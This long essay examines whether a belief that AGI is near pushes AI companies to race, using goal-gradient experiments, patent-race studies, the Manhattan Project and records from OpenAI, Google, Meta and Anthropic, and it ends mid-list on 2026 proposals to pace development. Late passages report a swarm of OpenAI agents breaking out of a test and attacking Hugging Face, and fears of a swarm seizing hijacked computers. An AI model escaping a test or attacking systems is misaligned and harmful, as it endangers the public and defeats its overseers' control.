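Psychologists have studied the effect of distance from a goal for much longer, though mostly in subjects without rivals. In 1932 the American psychologist Clark Hull predicted that animals would speed up as they approached a goal, a pattern called the goal gradient. He then timed rats over each six-foot section of a straight runway and found that they ran faster the closer they were to the food.

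Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) looked for the same pattern among customers of a university café. A customer received a stamp for each coffee and a free coffee after ten stamps. On 949 completed cards, the average time between purchases fell by 20%, or 0.7 days, from the start of the card to the end.

A growing coffee habit would not explain the speedup. Customers who started a second card slowed to their original pace and then sped up again. The researchers also gave 42 customers cards that earned no free coffee, and those customers bought coffee less often as their cards filled up.

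But the 20% applies only to people who finished a card. When Kivetz and colleagues bought back 73 unfinished cards, they found no steady acceleration. A near reward seems to speed up people who are already pursuing it, and many cardholders were not pursuing it.

Customers might also have hurried because they valued a free coffee more when they could have it sooner, as discounting predicts. To separate the two explanations, Kivetz and colleagues gave 108 customers either an empty card with ten spaces or a card with twelve spaces and two stamps already on it. Both groups needed ten more purchases. Customers with the empty card took 15.6 days on average to fill it, and those with the two free stamps took 12.7. The researchers concluded that effort depends on the share of the original distance that remains, which the free stamps reduced from 100% to 83%.

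If companies behave the same way, one that has worked towards human-level AI for seven years and expects to need three more would feel more urgency than a new company that also expects to need three years. The first has 30% of the distance left, while the new company has all of it left. Describing past progress differently could also make people hurry, even if the goal were no closer.

Other studies give the loyalty-card result some support. Silicon Canals describes an experiment by Joseph Nunes and Xavier Drèze, also published in 2006, with 300 cards at a car wash. Of the customers whose card came with two free stamps, 34% earned the free wash, compared with 19% of those who started with an empty card but needed the same number of washes. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2024 repeat of a related 1999 study, in which people said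 they would make more effort for a near goal than a distant one. That study did not involve loyalty cards, so it supports the general idea but not the 20% figure.

Jang, Urminsky and Goswami (2023), in *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, cite earlier laboratory studies that failed to find people working harder as they neared a reward. Participants did not walk faster as they approached food or money, or pull harder on an apparatus to earn a cigarette. In their own experiments, Jang and her colleagues separated when people completed a goal from when they received the money, and found that both affected people's choices. An engineer could therefore feel drawn to finish a system even if her company would not profit from it for years.

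### When rivals are near the finish

Economists have run experiments on patent races, in which players invest money each round and the first to reach a target wins a prize. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) used one to test a model by Harris and Vickers, which predicts that the leader will invest more than the follower and that tied players will invest more as they approach the target.

Level players did invest more near the end. But players invested more as they progressed whether or not they were level, and Zizzo could not explain why. The theory's predictions about the gap between competitors were less accurate. Leaders invested no more than followers unless the follower was far behind, and a widening gap did not leave only one serious competitor. Zizzo concluded that the experiment gave the theory only limited support.

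*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) describes a later experiment with several prizes, in which most races did settle into a pattern where one competitor stayed ahead. In theory, small changes in the rules can decide whether competition continues, but participants reacted to such changes much less sharply than the theory predicts.

For *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, the economists Sinda Kassab and Huan Xie varied how far players started from the target. Each of the 94 participants played ten races to 16 points. In five long races, at least one player started from zero, and in five short races everyone started with at least eight points. Players could invest 0, 1 or 2 points each round, at a rising cost. According to the theory, their investment should depend only on the gap between them, not on their distance from the target.

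Players invested 13% more in the short races overall, which looks like clear evidence that a near finish makes people try harder. But half the sessions began with the long races and half with the short ones, and the order turned out to matter:

| Sessions | Average investment, long races | Average investment, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Long races first | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| Short races first | 1.03 | 1.30 |
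| All | 1.19 | 1.34 |

In the first half of the sessions, before anyone had played both kinds of race, players invested 1.35 points in long races and 1.30 in short ones, so there is no sign that a short distance raised investment. The overall difference comes mainly from people who played the short races first and then invested much less in the long ones. They may have learned by then that followers rarely win, since followers' investment fell the most. Kassab and Xie also suspect that players learned over time.

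Distance from the finish may matter more for cooperation than for effort. Kassab and Xie describe an earlier experiment in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who did not, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. This matches the prediction that restraint becomes harder to maintain when few rounds remain.

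Being near the top of a ranking can also make people less cooperative. Suppose a deal would earn a company 10 and its rival 15, while refusing it would earn each of them 5. Accepting would double the company's earnings but let the rival pull ahead. In experiments with similar choices, Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez (2006, *Ranks and rivals*) found that people were less willing to maximise the joint gain when they and their rival were ranked second and third than when they were ranked 202nd and 203rd.

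Garcia and colleagues varied how close rivals were to the top of a ranking, not how close they were to a finish. But the leading AI companies are always near the top, however far off they think human-level AI is. If their leaders react like the participants, they may reject an agreement to slow down that would benefit everyone, because it would benefit a rival slightly more.

### Role-playing an AI race

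Role-play exercises look much more like the real situation. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several imagined years. They decide what to research, negotiate with one another and deal with crises, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It reports that races between teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold.

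These games can reveal problems that a two-player experiment leaves out, such as the theft of a rival's model or a conflict between a company and its own government, but they are poor evidence of how often those problems would occur. The designers decide how dangerous the technology is and how much a lead is worth, so players may race because the game rewards racing. The lessons also come from facilitators' observations, and no comparison group played the same game with human-level AI much further away. Players also lose nothing real when they give up an advantage, and they don't have to live with the result.

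### The race for the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, American and British scientists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. They had good reason to fear a German bomb, because the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, in a letter prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

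Many physicists still thought a bomb would need tons of uranium and so would be impractical. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of a rare form of uranium might be enough. They had no information about German work, which might already be ahead, but they argued that Britain should start anyway because the threat of a similar bomb was the only defence against a German one. In 1941 a British government committee estimated that the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, so a weapon that had seemed a remote possibility less than two years earlier now seemed near.

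Germany soon fell far behind. In early 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany kept only a small research programme. Its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team produced in Chicago in December 1942. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, grew to more than 100,000 workers. Many of its scientists still feared they were losing, because they knew that the German physicists were capable but knew very little about their work.

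In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit examined the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. Goudsmit was the scientific leader of Alsos, an American intelligence mission that was following the Allied armies across Europe. The papers convinced him that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. In his book *Alsos* (1947), he recalls telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the Allies would not have to use their own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

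The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up its own bomb project, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists planned to wait until after the test to discuss how the bomb should be used. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

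Alsos's findings were secret, so many of the scientists may not have known about them. But everyone knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and the work did not slow down. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that he did not think they had ever worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender. They tested the first bomb on 16 July, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later.

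So a belief about a rival can drive a race when the rival has almost dropped out, and the race can continue after the belief has gone. The German threat had persuaded people to start the project, but by the time it disappeared there were other reasons to finish. The United States was still at war with Japan, and military planners had discussed a Japanese fleet as a possible target as early as May 1943. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

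Scientists may have kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany dropped out of the race partly because they were close to finishing it. At the end of December 1944, Groves expected the first bomb to be ready around 1 August 1945, seven months later. Some scientists wanted to see the test before they discussed its consequences, which is consistent with the goal gradient. But the war with Japan would also explain why they carried on, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations. A better test would compare them with people who learned that their rival had dropped out when their own project was still years from completion.

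### From small experiments to large companies

Shoppers near a reward did more of what they were already doing, which was buying coffee, and that task gave them no way to cut corners. The equivalent at an AI company is staff working longer hours as the goal approaches, including those who work on safety. The extra effort makes the result more dangerous only if it goes into building models faster while the time for testing them stays the same or shrinks.

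The participants in the experiments also knew either where the finish was or how likely each round was to be the last. AI companies know neither. A customer with a nearly full coffee card can count the missing stamps, but an executive can feel close to AGI for years and be wrong. The goal gradient would then make her company hurry for much longer than the customer does.

Companies might be more careful than players with £2 at stake. They have customers to lose, lawyers and directors who can object, and employees whose job is to find problems. But investors can push them to move faster, and several leading developers are competing rather than two. In the experiment, players could see their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round. An AI company can test a rival's released model within hours but sees little of the rival's safety work. It may therefore copy the rival's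 speed without knowing how much testing came before the release.

AI companies still know far more about each other than the wartime physicists knew about Germany. They publish results, sell their products openly and hire each other's staff, so one of them is less likely to spend years racing a rival that has dropped out. They know less about each other's unreleased models. If companies keep their best systems unreleased for longer, each will have to guess how far the others have got, and fear of a rival's secret lead could again influence their decisions more than any actual lead.

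The motives that Rotblat described apply more directly to AI. AI researchers are also curious about whether their ideas will work and have careers to protect. Their companies have paying customers, which the Manhattan Project did not. If an AI company learned that every rival had given up, it would lose one reason to hurry but would still have products to sell and investors to repay.

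## How belief in a near goal has sped up AI companies

Like the wartime physicists, leaders of AI companies have left a written record of why they hurried. Part of it became public because Elon Musk sued Sam Altman and OpenAI, which the two men had co-founded. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the founders' messages from 2015 onwards. These messages are better evidence than interviews because the founders wrote most of them privately to one another.

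### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would be paid like start-up employees if the project succeeded. Musk answered that this was probably worth a conversation.

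Altman gave no date for AGI in that email, and his argument works equally well whether AGI is five or fifty years away, as long as it is inevitable and it matters who builds it first. Musk later told an interviewer that OpenAI existed because he thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. The founding of OpenAI is therefore good evidence that Altman and Musk cared who built AGI, but weak evidence that they thought it was near.

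In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding rose every year, and that within two or three years it might not pass 50% but would probably pass 10%. He asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. He set that deadline to help recruitment, since a result would make talented researchers take notice. He also warned against rushing to hire weak people.

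Competition for staff explains much of what OpenAI did in its first months. On the day OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all the founding staff. OpenAI raised each of their salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Any new laboratory might have done this to stop a rich rival from hiring its staff, whatever it thought about AGI.

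The clearest case of a forecast influencing a decision is a July 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, an increase of 10,000 to 100,000 times. In as little as four years, he wrote, a single overnight experiment could use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which put his forecast for AGI at 2023 to 2025. He concluded that OpenAI needed large amounts of capital. The next day Brockman reported that Musk now doubted that a nonprofit was the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk.

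Sutskever also expected that within three years AI would completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020, but the forecast had still given the founders a reason to look for money quickly.

They had other reasons too. During the negotiations over a new company, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, because he saw no other way for it to match Google's funding within a decade. People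 who expected AGI by 2025 would have seen little value in a plan that might take ten years.

By the end of 2018, Musk thought OpenAI had no chance of being relevant without billions of dollars a year. He wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", a name blacked out in the earlier court copy but shown in The Tech Emails Files, an index of trial exhibits. He was worried about the gap between the competitors. In March 2019 OpenAI cited the rising cost of computing when it created a company that could sell shares to investors. The company capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. The 2017 forecast probably made the founders want capital sooner, but Google's spending would have pushed them towards investors even if they had expected AGI in 2050.

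### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned that the final stage of AGI development could become a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

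Here the prospect of reaching AGI soon led to a promise of restraint. Three weeks after Altman sent Musk a draft, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis reported that some OpenAI staff already feared AGI was closer than they had thought, because the company's program for playing the video game Dota 2 had improved so sharply.

OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival applies only when that rival is clearly ahead. If the two are level, the rival is not about to get there "before" OpenAI, yet in the race models, level competitors close to the finish hurry most. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help. Shane Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 is close to the two-year trigger, but his forecast is for the whole field. OpenAI could accept it and still deny that any single project, including Google DeepMind, has a better-than-even chance.

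OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise still exists in a weak form. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required the new company to use the Charter's principles, according to Delaware News (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), counts the promise among the concessions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California won. But the group points out that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding. The attorneys general could still act if OpenAI broke its agreements with them.

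Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published in April, set out five new principles but left out the Charter's promise to step aside. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected times when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews, in *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June and the company had not announced that it had withdrawn it.

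Promising to help a rival is easy when AGI seems far off, and harder when the promise might soon have to be kept. That could explain why Altman stopped repeating it. Money could also be a reason. DT Next's *High-wire act* reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Few investors would welcome a commitment to stop competing, even if they thought it would never apply.

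The restructuring also gave OpenAI's nonprofit a financial reason to favour speed. The nonprofit receives extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the company at $500 billion and puts the target near $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this reward could bias the nonprofit's decisions about releasing models. The reward encourages growth whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2038, since both dates fall within the 15 years.

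### Google and Meta in 2025

In February 2025 Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the staff who work on its Gemini models that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", according to The New York Times. He thought Google could win if it "turbocharged" its efforts. He recommended being in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the sweet spot of productivity. He also wanted staff to use Google's own AI more for coding, and complained that the company's products had too many filters.

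Three months later, on stage with Hassabis, Brin said AGI would arrive before 2030, while Hassabis said just after. So Brin probably already believed AGI was close when he wrote the memo. But he presented 60 hours as the most productive working week, not as a temporary push. Google had also been trying to catch up with ChatGPT for more than two years, because a chatbot that answers questions threatens its search business. A founder with no opinion about AGI could have sent much the same memo, without the word "final".

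Mark Zuckerberg spent far more to speed up Meta's AI work. In June 2025 the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg then put Wang in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and told employees that superintelligence was "coming into sight". Altman said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Meta's planned capital spending for the year rose from $60–65 billion in January to $70–72 billion in October.

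Meta did this hiring after Llama 4, its model of April 2025, disappointed developers, and it needed better researchers to compete at all. Very high pay can make sense for ordinary reasons when a company spends tens of billions of dollars on chips, because a researcher who makes those chips 1% more productive is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Zuckerberg's explanation of the spending is better evidence that timing mattered to him. He told investors in October 2025 that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that Meta should build early to be ready for the most optimistic case. A month earlier he had said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk, because Meta would be badly placed if it had planned for superintelligence in five years and it was possible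 in three.

He also told investors that if he was wrong, Meta would use the extra computing power in its existing business, which could profitably use much more than it had, and at worst would stop building for a while. The possibility of early arrival therefore affected how soon Meta bought chips, but by his own account most of them would pay for themselves even if that didn't happen.

### Telling nearness from ordinary competition

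Leaders have reasons to mention AGI when they ask for money or longer hours, so their words alone can't settle why they hurried. The two explanations do predict different behaviour:

| What to look at | If nearness is the main reason | If ordinary competition is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans | They grow when leaders' dates move earlier and shrink when the dates move later | They follow customers' demand and rivals' spending |
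| Size of purchases | More chips than ordinary products could pay for | About as many as ordinary products can pay for |
| Pay | High rewards for the next few years, even for people no rival wants | Offers that match rivals' offers |
| Products | The company gives up profitable ones that do not lead to AGI | The company gives up unprofitable ones |

Google's spending provides a rough test of the first row. Hassabis estimated in January 2025 that human-level AI was three to five years away, and that December he estimated five to ten. Over the same year Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its planned capital spending from $75 billion to more than $90 billion. If Hassabis's forecast had determined the budget, it should have shrunk, or at least grown more slowly than planned. Demand from cloud customers explains the increase better. However, Hassabis does not set Alphabet's budget, and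 Brin expected human-level AI sooner than he did.

Even when only an early arrival of AGI could justify a company's spending, its leaders may not expect AGI soon. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion on chips that will last five years, and ordinary customers will pay $8 billion to use them. The purchase loses $2 billion unless AGI arrives within the five years, which would make the chips worth an extra $40 billion. Buying them therefore makes sense if the chance of AGI in that time is above 5%. An outsider who saw the accounts could conclude that the leaders put the chance at 5% or more, but they might still think AGI more likely to arrive in 2045.

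In *Our principles*, Altman gives a third reason for buying "huge amounts of compute" while revenue is relatively small. He attributes the purchases to a belief in universal prosperity, which requires cheap AI for everyone. That belief would justify large data centres however long human-level AI takes.

Contracts can also show how soon companies expect AGI. For years, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), who traced the history of this clause, found that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. A partner that expected AGI in two years would pay far more to remove such a clause than one that expected it in fifty, so the price would be evidence of Microsoft's beliefs. But the companies changed many terms at once, and outsiders cannot separate the price of this change from the rest. Microsoft might also have paid to avoid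 arguing about what counts as AGI.

OpenAI's decision to drop video generation and concentrate on coding tools for businesses fits both columns of the table. DT Next reports that insiders described such cuts as discipline before the share sale. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate had just passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's was $24 billion. A company behind a rival in sales would concentrate on the rival's best-selling product even if it didn't expect AGI soon.

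### Anthropic's reason for competing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They build powerful AI even though they think it may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. They argue that if it is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the front. The company also says safety researchers need to study the most advanced models, and that a leading company has more influence on rivals and the law.

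Like Altman's in 2015, this argument depends more on human-level AI being inevitable than on its being near. Anthropic at first acted on it cautiously. It finished training an early version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a rush of competing products.

A month later TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had shown investors. In it the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This is a very explicit statement of belief in a near and decisive lead, although Anthropic made it while raising money. The prediction also looks doubtful so far. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese model only about four months behind the best American one.

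The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the rush to superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers (*AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026), Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to build it first because the company considered itself the only responsible laboratory. Tan's model of preemption predicts the same behaviour, since a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has an extra reason to launch first.

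Whether Anthropic's reasoning works depends on how its presence changes the other companies. Suppose it has a 40% chance of reaching AGI first and would then have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while its rivals would have a 20% chance. The overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. If Anthropic dropped out and its rivals behaved as before, the risk would rise to 20%, so it is right to compete. But if its competition makes the rivals less careful, and their risk would be only 15% without it, the overall risk would fall from 16% to 15% if it left. In this example, Anthropic does harm if its presence raises the rivals' risk by more than four percentage points, even though it is half as likely as they are to cause a disaster if it reaches AGI first.

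Nobody has measured how much belief in a near goal has sped up AI companies. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames Anthropic's rift with OpenAI for something like a race to build stronger models. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, so Anthropic's influence has not been only to speed up the race.

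Anthropic had promised in that policy to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did, with a narrow exception. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk.

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the general pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

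Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become less willing to regulate, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements by itself. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that with AI advancing so fast, promises that bound only Anthropic no longer made sense.

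Critics reply that the pledge was written for this situation. A promise to stop is useful only if a company keeps it even when stopping would hurt its business. Chris Painter of METR told Time that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. Under the new condition, Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is. The condition also has a weakness that the old pledge did not. If three companies are within a few months of one another and each will pause only with a significant lead, none will pause, however dangerous their models become.

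Anthropic's reasoning was mostly about the gap between competitors, but nearness also mattered. In 2023 the thresholds that would have required a pause were hypothetical. By July 2026, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. The pledge had become harder to keep, as OpenAI's promise had. Commercial pressure added to the difficulty, because a company whose revenue more than triples in a few months has much more to lose from falling behind than it had in 2023. A good test of the pledge in 2023 would have been to ask Anthropic what it would do if the thresholds came close and its rivals had not slowed down. The 2024 exception suggests it had begun to consider that by then.

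### Is there a race to AGI at all?

There may be no race by a strict definition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that someone is racing to AGI only if they make their decisions about AI mainly to get there before others. They also say that a race needs a finish line, so no one races to have the highest GDP. They did not think such a race was under way in 2025, though some people already talked as if it were. Most of the company decisions described above do not meet this definition, or at least cannot be shown to meet it.

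The case is strongest for the supposed race between countries. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first. China's leaders clearly want their country to be strong in AI, but their policies mostly promote its use in factories, services and government. Both countries can do well in that kind of economic competition, and there is no single moment when one of them wins. He thought the claim that China was racing came largely from Americans, some of whom stood to gain from it.

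Others doubt that anyone could keep a lead long enough to win. In 2023 a Google engineer's leaked memo, *We Have No Moat*, argued that freely available models were closing the gap with Google's. It added that secrecy was hopeless because Google's researchers regularly left for competitors and took their knowledge with them. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that reaching a given capability a few months early would bring no lasting advantage. They expect the benefits of AI to depend on how well a society puts it to use, a process that takes decades.

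Some of this evidence has since weakened. In September 2025, four months after Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the large Chinese company Alibaba, said artificial superintelligence was its goal. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published a month earlier, still fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, because its main targets are for the adoption of AI devices and agents, which should reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China was not set on racing.

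The argument that open models and staff moves erode a company's lead has weakened more. A researcher who changes jobs can take ideas with her, but not a data centre or an unreleased model that does a quarter of her former employer's research. Companies have also become more secretive, as Anthropic was about the evidence behind METR's assessment. If AI is speeding up AI research, as METR concluded, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. But a company that speeds up won't necessarily extend its lead, because its rivals may be getting the same help from their own models.

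American politicians have moved towards the race view with less evidence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan. Rendall and colleagues record that by September 2026 President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements show that the United States talks about racing, and perhaps intends to, but they are not evidence about China.

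The current race, then, looks most like an intense commercial contest among a few American companies, some of whose leaders also believe that a decisive prize is near. The Chinese government's part in it is much less clear.

### How race talk creates the belief

Talk of a race can start one, even if the people who first described it were mistaken. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separated the danger of such talk from the danger of an actual race, in which competitors neglect safety, and the danger of someone winning, which could concentrate power. People who think they are in a race become less willing to talk to the other side, share safety research or accept rules that slow them down. The other side sees this and may conclude that it is in a race too.

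An example shows how the belief can become true. Two laboratories are each eight years from AGI, and each will double its spending if it thinks the other is within five years. Neither has a reason to hurry until a newspaper wrongly reports that both are five years away. Each laboratory knows the report is wrong about itself but not that it is wrong about its rival, so both double their spending. If this cuts the remaining time to five years, the report becomes accurate. Anyone who checks then will see the two laboratories racing and wrongly conclude that the report was accurate when it was published.

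Musk's rule from 2016, that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", makes this kind of mistake more likely. The rule is sensible for one company, since being surprised by a rival would hurt it. But if every company follows it, each overestimates the others and spends more as a result.

In one of the emails, from July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about Beijing's plan to make AI in China by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that he agreed completely. The three were already discussing a new structure, and this one article was enough to add a foreign rival to their reasons.

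Companies can also benefit from talk of a race with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note OpenAI's argument that restricting the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in that race. In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman presented commercial competition as a source of progress and the most capable AI as a growing national concern. Such arguments may be sincere, but they also give a company a patriotic reason to oppose rules that would cost it money, so the arguments would probably be common even if China had no interest in AGI.

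The same belief has repeatedly led people to start new competitors. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google would not be first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to give safety higher priority, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after turning against OpenAI. Each founder could argue that the race was happening anyway and that a more responsible company should join it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, and the founders' good intentions would offset this only if they made their companies much more careful than the ones they set out to beat.

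## When a near goal leads builders to ask for a slower pace

In 2026, staff and leaders of several AI companies asked for a way to slow down because they thought AI might soon take over much of AI research. Employees of the leading companies made the first joint request on 28 July, in a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it in full.

The signers wrote that the "world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research". They warned that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development.

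The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagreed about when to slow down could therefore sign the same text. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but that having no plan would be negligent. His colleague Jason Wolfe thought the work was urgent because many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

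In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the statement's first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signers included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

In an early count that Zvi quotes, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind unit. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and probably include many people who do no research. Those who did not sign may still have agreed. The list shows that some people at the top of these companies shared the worry, but not how common it was.

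The signers may also have been reacting to an accident. Earlier in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the attack was public by the time the statement appeared. But in its endorsement, Anthropic cited its own research on self-improving AI, published in June, so Anthropic at least already had reasons to want a way to pace development when the attack happened.

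### Amodei's three steps

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported the warning. Alignment research tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low, but put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

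A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive also wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

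Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models show the problems clearly enough to study, and he thought an extra year or two of research before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a month of delay reduces risk more near the goal than far from it. The race models do not include this reason to slow down.

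He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
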